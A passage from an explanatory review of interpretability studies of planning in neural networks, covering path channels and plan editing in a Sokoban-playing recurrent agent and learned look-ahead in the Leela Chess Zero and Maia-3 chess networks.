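A more systematic test used 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths. In each level, the agent starts next to a box that it can push onto a target at the corridor's mouth. Doing so would block the agent from reaching a second box at the far end. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra steps for corridors of length 2, one for length 6, two for length 10 and three for length 14. In the longest corridors, the decoded path grew backward from the far end, and the blocking push disappeared from the plan when the path reached the entrance. An agent following a rule of thumb about boxes near corridors would not obviously need more time for a longer corridor.

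### Sending the agent the long way round

To test whether the agent uses these notes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which it could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along one. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" at the squares of the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

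| Success rate | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors often worked too, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route can deter the agent from taking it. The edits also worked less often without the "never" vectors, especially for the agent's own path, so part of their effect came from steering the agent away from one route rather than toward the other. Even so, the probe vectors worked much more often than the random ones, and the notes pass the second test, that the system uses them.

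The researchers also improved the agent's play. It needed extra time to solve any of 200 levels in which a box could block a corridor. When they added a note that the agent would step into the corridor, or that the box would go elsewhere, it solved many of these levels immediately.

An edited plan doesn't necessarily last. In an almost empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the plan during the first four steps to send a box along a winding route. The agent followed that route for those steps, then switched to a simpler one when the editing stopped. They also couldn't make the agent push a box against a wall from which the box could never reach a target. The network apparently keeps revising its plan, so it may undo a researcher's change to one part.

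### When planning appears, and where else

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. The notes became readable early, and the copies with more readable notes gained more from extra time. This fits the idea that the notes are part of planning, but almost any two abilities that improve during training will correlate across such copies. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained for two billion steps, most of the benefit from extra time appeared in the first 70 million steps. The benefit then kept growing for hard levels but shrank for medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned quicker rules for them.

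Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in DRC networks that run one or nine ticks per move, and in a ResNet that plays Sokoban. Unlike the recurrent agents that remember a maze or an instruction, the ResNet has no hidden state in which to keep a plan between moves, so it has to work out any plan again from each new screen. Their preliminary probing results also point to planning in a DRC that plays Mini PacMan, a simplified version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

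### From probes to path channels

A probe mixes many channels. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the top layer and found features for the four moves, but then noticed that single channels represented the moves better. The channel for "up" matched the agent's upward moves with an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.84 for the autoencoder's feature. In the later paper, they inspected all 96 channels across the three layers by eye.

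Of the network's 96 channels, 59 are called path channels. Twenty of these each represent box movements in a single direction. A "box right" channel, for example, is active on the squares from which the agent will later push a box right. Ten do the same for the agent's own movements, and 29 combine several directions. Of the remaining 37 channels, eight represent the next move, eight mainly mark targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

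To test this division, the researchers repeatedly erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps, but let the network recompute those channels from the latest picture. Erasing the path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent. The path channels therefore hold most of the plan that persists from one move to the next.

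Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels to change the agent's next move, counting an edit as successful if it could produce any one of the alternative moves. Edits to the box channels worked 86.3 per cent of the time and edits to the agent channels 53.2 per cent, compared with 82.5 and 20.7 per cent for edits with probes. They conclude that probes find a predictive representation and not a causal one, but channel edits have a large advantage only for the agent's own movements. For boxes, the two methods differ by 3.8 percentage points and their error ranges overlap.

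Some channels represent the near future, up to about ten steps ahead, and others the more distant future. This lets the network represent plans in which two boxes cross the same square in different directions. Suppose the first box will go right and the second will go down. The short-term "right" channel is active on that square and suppresses the short-term "down" channel, while a long-term "down" channel stores the later move. Once the first box has passed, the suppression ends and the second box's move transfers to the short-term "down" channel.

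### A path through a corridor

As an example, suppose a corridor has seven squares, with the agent on square 1, a box on square 2 and a target on square 7. The agent has to push the box right from squares 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. In a simplified version of the network's real rule, each square in the "box right" channel adds the values of its two neighbours to its own at each update, up to a maximum of 1.

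| | 1 (agent) | 2 (box) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First update | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second update | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the terms that Taufeeque and colleagues use, the network does the following:

1. Kernels that read the picture detect the box and the target. They activate the channel on the box's square and on the square just before the target.
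2. Plan extension kernels lengthen both ends. A forward kernel passes activation from each square to the one on its right, and a backward kernel passes it to the one on its left.
3. Negative signals from the picture and from the target channels cancel any activation that spills onto the agent's square or the target. Without them the path would run on past the target.
4. The two ends meet on square 4. Forward extension alone would have needed four updates instead of two.
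5. An "agent right" channel copies the path one square to the left, because the agent has to stand behind the box. It is now active on squares 1 to 5.
6. Other channels pick out the move on the agent's own square, which is "right", and spread it over the whole board. The last layers turn it into the agent's action.
7. The agent is now on square 2 and the box on square 3. The new picture sends a negative signal to square 2, which removes the completed push from the plan.

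If the corridor bends, other kernels pass activation from the "right" channel to the "down" channel. These kernels have smaller weights, so a path continues straight when possible.

The clean forward and backward patterns are averages over many kernels, and most individual kernels are shifted or spread over an extra square or two. The general scheme also appeared in four other networks that differed only in their random starting weights. An automatic version of the labelling method found similar path channels in them, and their averaged kernels had the same forward and backward pattern.

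### Dead ends and competing paths

A path that grows one square at a time sometimes runs into a wall. Walls produce negative values in the path channels, and the extension kernels carry these back along the path just as they carry positive ones. Suppose three squares in a row have the value 1 and the wall at the end has −2. If each square adds the value of the next square toward the wall, and the result is kept between −1 and 1, the three squares go from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 1, −1), (1, 0, −1), (1, −1, −1) and (0, −1, −1). The path disappears from its far end back to where it branched off, and another branch can grow from there.

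Taufeeque and colleagues traced this in a 20-by-20 level. The path growing back from the target went straight through a junction, turned a corner and hit a wall. The negative value spread back to the junction, and the other branch then grew until it connected with the path from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the path continued through the wall. They repeated the edit in 512 levels, at places where a square's activation had suddenly dropped next to a negative activation. The edit prevented the drop in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels but in only 48.9 per cent for short-term ones, where negative values also have other functions.

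One of these functions is to choose between paths. On any square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, so a small lead grows. Suppose "down" has the value 0.6 and "right" has 0.5, and each update multiplies a value by 1.5 and subtracts the rival's. The values become 0.40 and 0.15, and then 0.45 and −0.18, so only "down" is left. The network behaved this way in a level with two equally good routes. When the researchers removed the kernels that connect the two directions, both routes stayed active. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had been unable to find several plans represented at the same time or anything that decided between them, but the later experiment revealed both.

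This suppression appears very early in training. A measure that compares how strongly each direction supports itself and suppresses the others reached its maximum after 19 million of the two billion steps. But the measure depends almost entirely on the signs of the weights, so even weights of 0.01 and −0.01 would give the maximum. The network's actual weights kept growing long afterwards.

The network can keep a longer path over a shorter one. The researchers put two unfinished paths into the hidden state, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each missing two squares. The network completed both and kept the longer one, whose activation was stronger when it arrived. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network kept the shorter path. In ordinary play all paths start from nothing, so the shortest usually connects first, and the network can therefore favor short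 routes without measuring their length.

This experiment is close to the stronger form of the third test, in which a researcher inserts a false value and checks whether the next value follows from it. The network extended paths that it had not started. The rule it applied corresponds to part of the game's rule, since a box pushed right moves one square right unless something blocks it.

### Helping plans travel further

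The convolutional layers can process a board of any size, but the last layers accept only the training size, ten by ten squares including the outer wall. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced those last layers with a seven-parameter rule that reads the next move from the top convolutional layer. The network then solved 59 of 480 levels that were larger than the training boards in both dimensions. On one of the solved levels, it took 128 extra steps before its first move.

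The later paper explains one reason for the failures. On large boards, the activation fades as a path gets longer, and the path stops after 10 to 15 squares. If each square passed on 0.9 of its activation, for example, only 12 per cent would be left after 20 squares. Multiplying 0.9 by 1.2 would give 1.08, so the activation would no longer fade. Taufeeque and colleagues applied the same factor of 1.2 to the kernels that update the hidden state from the layer below and from the previous tick. This raised the largest size at which the network solved the zigzag level from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25, and the largest size for the level with the dead end from 20 by 20 to 40 by 40.

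The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40-by-40 level as 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows that the plan gets stuck in a loop with 1.4. The correct factor therefore seems to be 1.2. A larger factor also strengthens wrong paths, which may be why they become harder to clear.

This repair is good evidence for the explanation, because the researchers found a specific fault in the plan and corrected it without further training. By Sharkey and colleagues' standard, the repair shows understanding that achieves a practical goal. But scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well than scaling all the kernels of that kind, which suggests that the path channels don't extend a plan alone.

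### Comparison with a search program

Taufeeque and colleagues say a search algorithm needs four things: a way to represent positions, a rule for what each action leads to, a way to decide what to explore next, and a way to choose among the results. A*, which finds shortest paths, is a useful comparison.

| | A* | The network |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | Stores each position separately | Stores planned directions on a single copy of the board |
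| Results of actions | Applies the game's rules | Shifts activation by one square, with negative values at obstacles |
| What to explore next | The position with the lowest sum of steps taken and estimated steps remaining | All growing paths at once, with straight extensions favoured over turns |
| Final choice | The shortest complete path | The path with the strongest activation, usually the first to connect |

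A* also keeps a list of positions it has yet to explore, so it can return to any of them and can establish that a level has no solution. The published account of the network describes nothing equivalent to this list. The network can drop a failed branch and grow another, but in the enlarged levels it sometimes repeated the same loop without trying the alternatives. However, it can extend many paths in one tick, while A* examines one position at a time.

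Whether this counts as search depends partly on the definition. The 2024 paper claimed conclusive evidence that the network has a plan. Its probes gave very little evidence of search, but it concluded that the evidence as a whole, including the network's behaviour, strongly suggests search. It did not rule out heuristics that cover several steps. The 2025 paper goes further and calls the network a mesa-optimizer, a 2019 term for a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. It treats the strength of a path's activation as the network's own measure of value, which differs from the training reward because it leaves out the penalty for each step. The network does compare alternatives and keep the stronger one. But it is doubtful how far this strength represents a goal, since it also depends on the path's direction, with the weights favouring "down" over "right"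 when two paths are otherwise equal.

Much of the play is also unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box partway, moves another and then returns to the first, which saves steps, but the researchers don't know what triggers the switch. Moving the agent by one square can change which plan wins, for no apparent reason. The paper mentions heuristics that prevent fatal pushes but does not describe how they work, although Sokoban is difficult because such pushes must be avoided. Values from a formula based on object positions and future moves correlated at 0.66 with the activity of the box channels, but at only 0.48 with that of the 29 combined channels. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds. They report no experiment in which a program built from the described parts plays in the network's place, so the account has not passed the fourth test, completeness.

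Sokoban may also be unusually well suited to this kind of plan. Bush and colleagues point out that the boxes and targets are obvious places to start a path. Nothing moves unless the player moves it, so a planned route remains valid until the player changes something. In chess the opponent replies to every move, so a network that looks ahead would need to represent more than a route.

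## Do chess networks compute future moves, and do they act on them?

A chess program such as AlphaZero looks ahead explicitly with a search that tries a move on an internal copy of the board, then a reply, then another move. Anyone can read the list of positions the search has examined. In a single pass, the program's neural network gives every legal move a probability (the policy) and estimates who will win (the value). It is much harder to see whether that pass also contains look-ahead.

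Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how the two parts work together in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. At each position in its tree, the search follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

Here $P(a)$ is the policy's probability for the move, $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $Q(a)$ is its average result so far. Suppose the policy gives a quiet move 60 per cent and a winning sacrifice 5 per cent. Let $c$ be 2 and $Q$ be 0.2 for the quiet move and 0 for the untried sacrifice. The search first tries the sacrifice after 21 visits to the quiet move. If the policy gives the sacrifice only 1 per cent, that takes about 200 visits. The policy therefore affects how much search is needed, but enough search can overcome a bad policy.

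Leela's policy also plays well without any search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that an online player using a slightly smaller policy network alone reached a Lichess rating above 2600, far above most amateurs.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for concepts that chess players already use, unlike the unnamed ones that grandmasters studied in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. Some concepts were simple, such as whether the player has two bishops, and others were scores for king safety or threats from Stockfish 8's evaluation formula. They trained a linear probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers, and repeated this for copies of the network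 saved during a million training steps. The probes used positions from human games, which were not in AlphaZero's training data.

For many concepts, the probes did poorly on the raw input and on the untrained network. Their accuracy began to improve after the network had trained for about 32,000 steps. In the trained network, accuracy usually rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. The poor results on the input and the untrained network make it unlikely that the probes computed these concepts themselves.

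Two results hint at look-ahead. First, a probe for whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move kept getting more accurate through the network's layers. Second, the largest errors of a probe for Stockfish's total score included 12 positions where the probe scored White much higher than Stockfish's formula did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. The formula can treat the queen as safe because Stockfish's search plays out exchanges before applying it. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so McGrath and colleagues suggest that its network has to anticipate the capture. But a network could also lower Black's score whenever White attacks the queen, without computing any later position.

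McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows correlation, not causation. One example is imbalance, a Stockfish score for the combination of pieces on each side. Probes could read it from early layers but not from the last one, and it added almost nothing to a formula that predicted AlphaZero's value output from such concepts. The network may use imbalance to compute something else, or it may represent imbalance without using it.

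### Puzzles that a weaker network gets wrong

Jenner and colleagues directly tested whether a chess network uses the future moves it computes. They studied a version of Leela's policy network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, which they had retrained slightly so that it needed only the current board. The network is a transformer that keeps a separate residual stream for each of the 64 squares, so it is possible to change what it stores at one square and leave the others alone.

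A "move" here means one turn by one player, so the side to play makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In one puzzle, White puts a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight to g6.

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept those that met three conditions:

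1. A much smaller network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10 per cent, even when it saw the position in which the player had to make that move.
2. Leela gave each of those moves at least 50 per cent.
3. The smaller network gave the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, so that the line was fairly predictable.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. For each one, the researchers made a corrupted version by adding or removing a pawn or by moving another piece. They chose a change that made Leela rate the correct first move as bad but barely affected the smaller network's output. This was meant to isolate what Leela computes beyond simpler rules.

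They then ran Leela on the original puzzle, replacing the activations for one square at one layer with those from the corrupted version. They measured the effect in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct first move. At layer 10, replacing the activations for the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Excluding that square, the square altered in the corrupted version and the first move's landing square, the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. So Leela's choice of the first move depends on information stored at the square where the player will move two turns later.

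### From the later move back to the first

An attention head in this network has 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Patching the heads one at a time identified L12H12, a head in layer 12. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, its largest weight carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square.

Jenner and colleagues set only this weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million such weights in the network. In just over a tenth of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, which would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Removing all 4,095 other weights in the head did much less. In most puzzles, zeroing the single weight had a smaller effect, so Leela must have other routes for this information or other ways to find the move.

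Other heads follow how pieces move. The researchers identified 22 heads whose weights connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the example, they blocked information leaving h4 through the rook heads, except to the square where the rook stood. The network could still represent the rook's move to h4 but could not use these heads to represent what the rook would attack from there. Across puzzles with more than three moves, this kind of block lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of cases. Blocking heads for the wrong kind of piece, or blocking a random square, had little effect. These results are the best evidence that Leela works out the consequences of a move that nobody has played yet.

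The researchers also trained a probe to find the third move's landing square $t_3$ from the activations $h$ and the first move's landing square $t_1$:

$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

The probe scores every square $y$ by comparing the activations at $y$ with those at $t_1$, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probe learns $U$, $V$ and $c$ during training. The best probe was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for probes on an untrained network. A predictor that saw the board and used simple tactical rules would be a harder baseline to beat, but the way the puzzles were chosen makes easy guesses less likely. The smaller network rarely found the third move even after the first two had been played.

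The selection of puzzles also limits how far these results apply. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The effects were much weaker when the reply landed on a different square. In those puzzles, removing the other 4,095 weights of L12H12 had a larger effect than removing the special one. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

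### Five and seven moves ahead

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extends these experiments to longer lines and sorts the puzzles by where the moves land. Each new landing square gets the next number, and moves that land on the same square share a number. The knight sacrifice is labeled 112, because the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4. A line whose three moves land on three different squares is labeled 123.

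For the third move, patching had the strongest effect in 112 puzzles, a weaker one in 123 and the weakest in 122, where the player recaptures on the square the opponent has just moved to. The same order held for the fifth move. Patching its square had a large effect in 11223, where the last three moves repeat the 112 pattern, and almost none in 11233. The attention head L12H12 also carried information from the fifth move back to the first in several kinds of puzzle. Cruz concludes that the network reuses a general mechanism at different points in a line. There are exceptions, such as 12334, where the head carried information from the third move although the pattern predicted the fifth.

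The seventh move seems to be near the limit of how far ahead the network looks. Patching that move's square had a small effect, and a probe could locate the square only slightly better in the trained network than in a random one.

Probes could read the opponent's future moves, but patching the squares where those moves land had no significant direct effect. In one group of puzzles, the fourth move, which is the opponent's, was harder to read than the fifth, even though a search program has to choose the fourth move before it can generate the position for the fifth. The network may instead represent a series of its own moves that works against the opponent's likely replies, and store those replies less directly.

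Cruz also looked for alternative lines. Of more than four million puzzles, 609 had two suitable lines, with Leela giving each first move a probability of at least 30 per cent. Changing the landing square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. This suggests that Leela represents both lines, but not necessarily that it compares them, because the probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent. If two first moves start at 50 per cent and damage to one line lowers its first move's score by 1, the other move rises to 73 per cent even if nothing else in the network has changed.

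### Correct moves that disappear before the output

All of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles were ones that Leela solved. Sandmann and colleagues asked what happens in puzzles it fails. They read out a move after every layer by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero and passing the result to the policy output. (They kept the later layers' rescaling of the activations, because the policy output relies on it.) They then had these truncated networks play one another, always choosing their top move:

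| Last layer included | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (input only) | 351 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1,082 |
| 11 | 1,117 |
| 12 | 1,356 |
| 13 | 1,670 |
| 14 (full network) | 2,268 |

Most of the later gain in Elo, the standard measure of chess strength, comes from the last few layers, shortly after the layers where patching the third move's square had its largest effects. In one puzzle that the full network solved, the early layers favoured captures, a later layer favoured a check, and layer 12 favoured a quiet rook move. Only the final output selected the winning knight sacrifice.

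In other puzzles, Leela ranks the correct move first at some intermediate layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 solved ones. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and Leela chose a quiet move in 68.3 per cent. Other Leela networks also drop correct moves they ranked first at earlier layers.

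Some of this could be luck. The readouts before the last layer provide 15 guesses, and if each had an independent 5 per cent chance of being right, at least one would be right 54 per cent of the time. Early layers also tend to favour captures, and many solutions are captures. But luck in the early layers can't explain the 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles in which the correct move was still ranked first after the attention part of the last layer and the final MLP then displaced it.

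These puzzles also showed signs of look-ahead. Patching the third move's landing square had an unusually large effect, as in the solved puzzles, and a probe identified that square with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. In one forgotten checkmate, removing a single weight in L12H12 lowered the probability of the correct move from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. Among puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at the second-last layer, removing that weight displaced the move in 29.9 per cent. The move stayed first in the other 70 per cent, so look-ahead through this route isn't its only support.

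### What displaces the solution

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play. They measured this with scores from Stockfish's formula. If layer $\ell$ gives move $m$ a probability $\pi_\ell(m)$, and playing $m$ changes a concept such as king safety by $\Delta c_m$, the layer's preference for the concept is

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

Suppose a sacrifice lowers the player's king safety by 50 points and a quiet move raises it by 20. A layer that weights the sacrifice at 60 per cent and the quiet move at 40 per cent scores $0.6 \times (-50) + 0.4 \times 20 = -22$. A later layer that weights them at 10 and 90 per cent scores $+13$. In ordinary games, Leela's early and middle layers favoured moves that threaten the opponent, and the later layers put more weight on the player's own safety.

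The researchers then shifted the activations at layer 13 to counter the network's tendency to reduce the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share it solved rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, and random shifts helped much less. They conclude that learned priors, meaning tendencies that work well in most training games, override the solution computed by look-ahead.

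That conclusion is plausible, but the push doesn't establish all of it. With the push, the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, where the readout had shown no solution for the priors to override. Most of the forgotten solutions are sacrifices, captures or checks, so making the network more aggressive would help with many of them whether or not look-ahead had found the move. A more specific test would be to strengthen only the information coming from the third move's square and check whether that also restores the solution.

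Training for the wrong goal is an unlikely explanation. Leela's developers train the policy to match how often the search visits each move, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits went to the correct move. The network's value output, computed after each move was played, also favoured the correct move in 97 per cent of cases. The full program recovers the solution given enough search time, though it needs more visits than it would with a policy read from the second-last layer. On puzzles that the final layer gets right, the search needs fewer visits with the final layer's policy.

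A mechanism can therefore affect the output without deciding it. Leela often doesn't play a checkmate even when its activations contain the follow-up move, because the last layers can weigh other factors against the attack. Jenner and colleagues' results alone are thus not enough to predict whether Leela will play the checkmate. A wrong move also doesn't show that the network failed to represent the right one.

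### More layers do not mean more moves ahead

Leela's move preferences change until the very end of the network, but this isn't true of every chess transformer. In *Decoding Chess Mastery*, Davis and Sukthankar studied a 12-layer network trained, like Karvonen's chess network, on lists of moves from human games. It receives each move as two words, the starting square and the destination. When they read out the intermediate layers, the scores by layer 9 already closely resembled the final ones, with a median cosine similarity of 0.92. The top choice often settled only in the last three layers, but the final layer usually also rated the moves favoured by early layers highly.

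They also averaged the attention weights of all 144 heads over the first 20 words of 1,000 games. The most common pattern looks like a large chequerboard and appears in 20 heads, each of which attends to all of one player's earlier moves. Heads with other patterns attend only to earlier starting squares or only to earlier destinations. Nearly all of these regular patterns are in layers 2 to 9.

Unlike the weights in Leela, these patterns connect places in a list, not squares on a board. A network could use them to reconstruct the position, but averaging over different games removes most of what depends on any particular position, so the patterns can't show whether a head has anything to do with a future move. Davis and Sukthankar suggest that the last five layers deal with long-term strategy, but they describe those layers' function as inconclusive.

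In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) examined a network whose skill can be adjusted. Maia-3 imitates human players and takes their Elo rating as an input. Raising that number makes it imitate stronger players, while all its weights stay the same. Litman removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn, at ratings from 700 to 2500, and recorded how much the score of a chosen move changed. If the effects in layer $\ell$ add up to $m_\ell$, their average depth is

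$$D = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

Suppose the effects at a low rating are 0.6 in layer 2 and 0.2 in layer 5, which gives a depth of 2.75. If at a high rating the effect in layer 5 rises to 0.6 and the effect in layer 2 stays the same, the depth becomes 3.5.

Litman found something similar in the real network for forks, moves that attack the king and queen together. Between ratings of 700 and 2500, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same at every rating, while two deeper heads contributed four to eight times as much to knight forks at the top rating as at the bottom. One of the deeper heads connects squares a knight's move apart, as Leela's knight heads do. Almost two thirds of the shift for knight forks came between ratings of 700 and 1200,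 so the shift mostly separates beginners from ordinary club players.

Litman points out that human experts also plan further ahead than beginners. But the shift in Maia-3 is a poor measure of planning, because it also occurred for quiet moves and for blunders that give away a piece. If the shift reflected how many moves ahead the network looks, it should be larger for longer checkmates. Compared with the best other move in the same position, the extra shift was 0.15 layers for checkmate in one, 0.10 for checkmate in two and 0.12 for checkmate in three, with overlapping error ranges. The later layers seem to add calculations specific to certain pieces and tactics. Litman ran the main experiments on one network with 23 million parameters and reports only initial results for a smaller and a larger one.

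### Search, limited look-ahead or recognition of patterns?

Pattern recognition could explain much of the evidence from Leela. Strong players know that a knight sacrifice on g6 can open the way for a checkmate on the h-file. A network that had learned this as one pattern might represent g6 and h4, the square of the later move, together. A probe would then find the future move, and damaging the network's activations for h4 would make the sacrifice less likely, even though the network had never computed the position after the pawn takes the knight. Cruz says that his experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

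The rook and knight heads are harder to explain as memorised tactics. The network seems to use the same heads to compute what a piece attacks now and what it would attack after a later move. L12H12 also handles many combinations of squares, and sometimes the fifth move as well as the third. A collection of memorised tactics wouldn't need such reusable parts. Leela most likely combines tactical patterns with limited look-ahead, mainly along its own future moves and in forcing positions.

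There is less evidence for search. A search program generates alternatives, evaluates where they lead and uses the results to decide what to examine next. Leela's policy may represent two lines at once, but nobody has shown that its evaluation of one line changes which line it develops further. The Sokoban network comes closer to search when it abandons a blocked path and extends another. It can take extra time to do so, whereas Leela's policy has to choose a move after 15 layers, however difficult the position is.

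In tactical puzzles, Leela's look-ahead passes the first two of the four tests, since researchers can decode future moves and the network uses them. The forgotten puzzles show that it fails the fourth test, completeness. The third test, updating by the game's rule, is still open. Researchers have damaged the representation of a later move, but they haven't replaced it with a different legal move and checked whether the rest of the line changes to fit.
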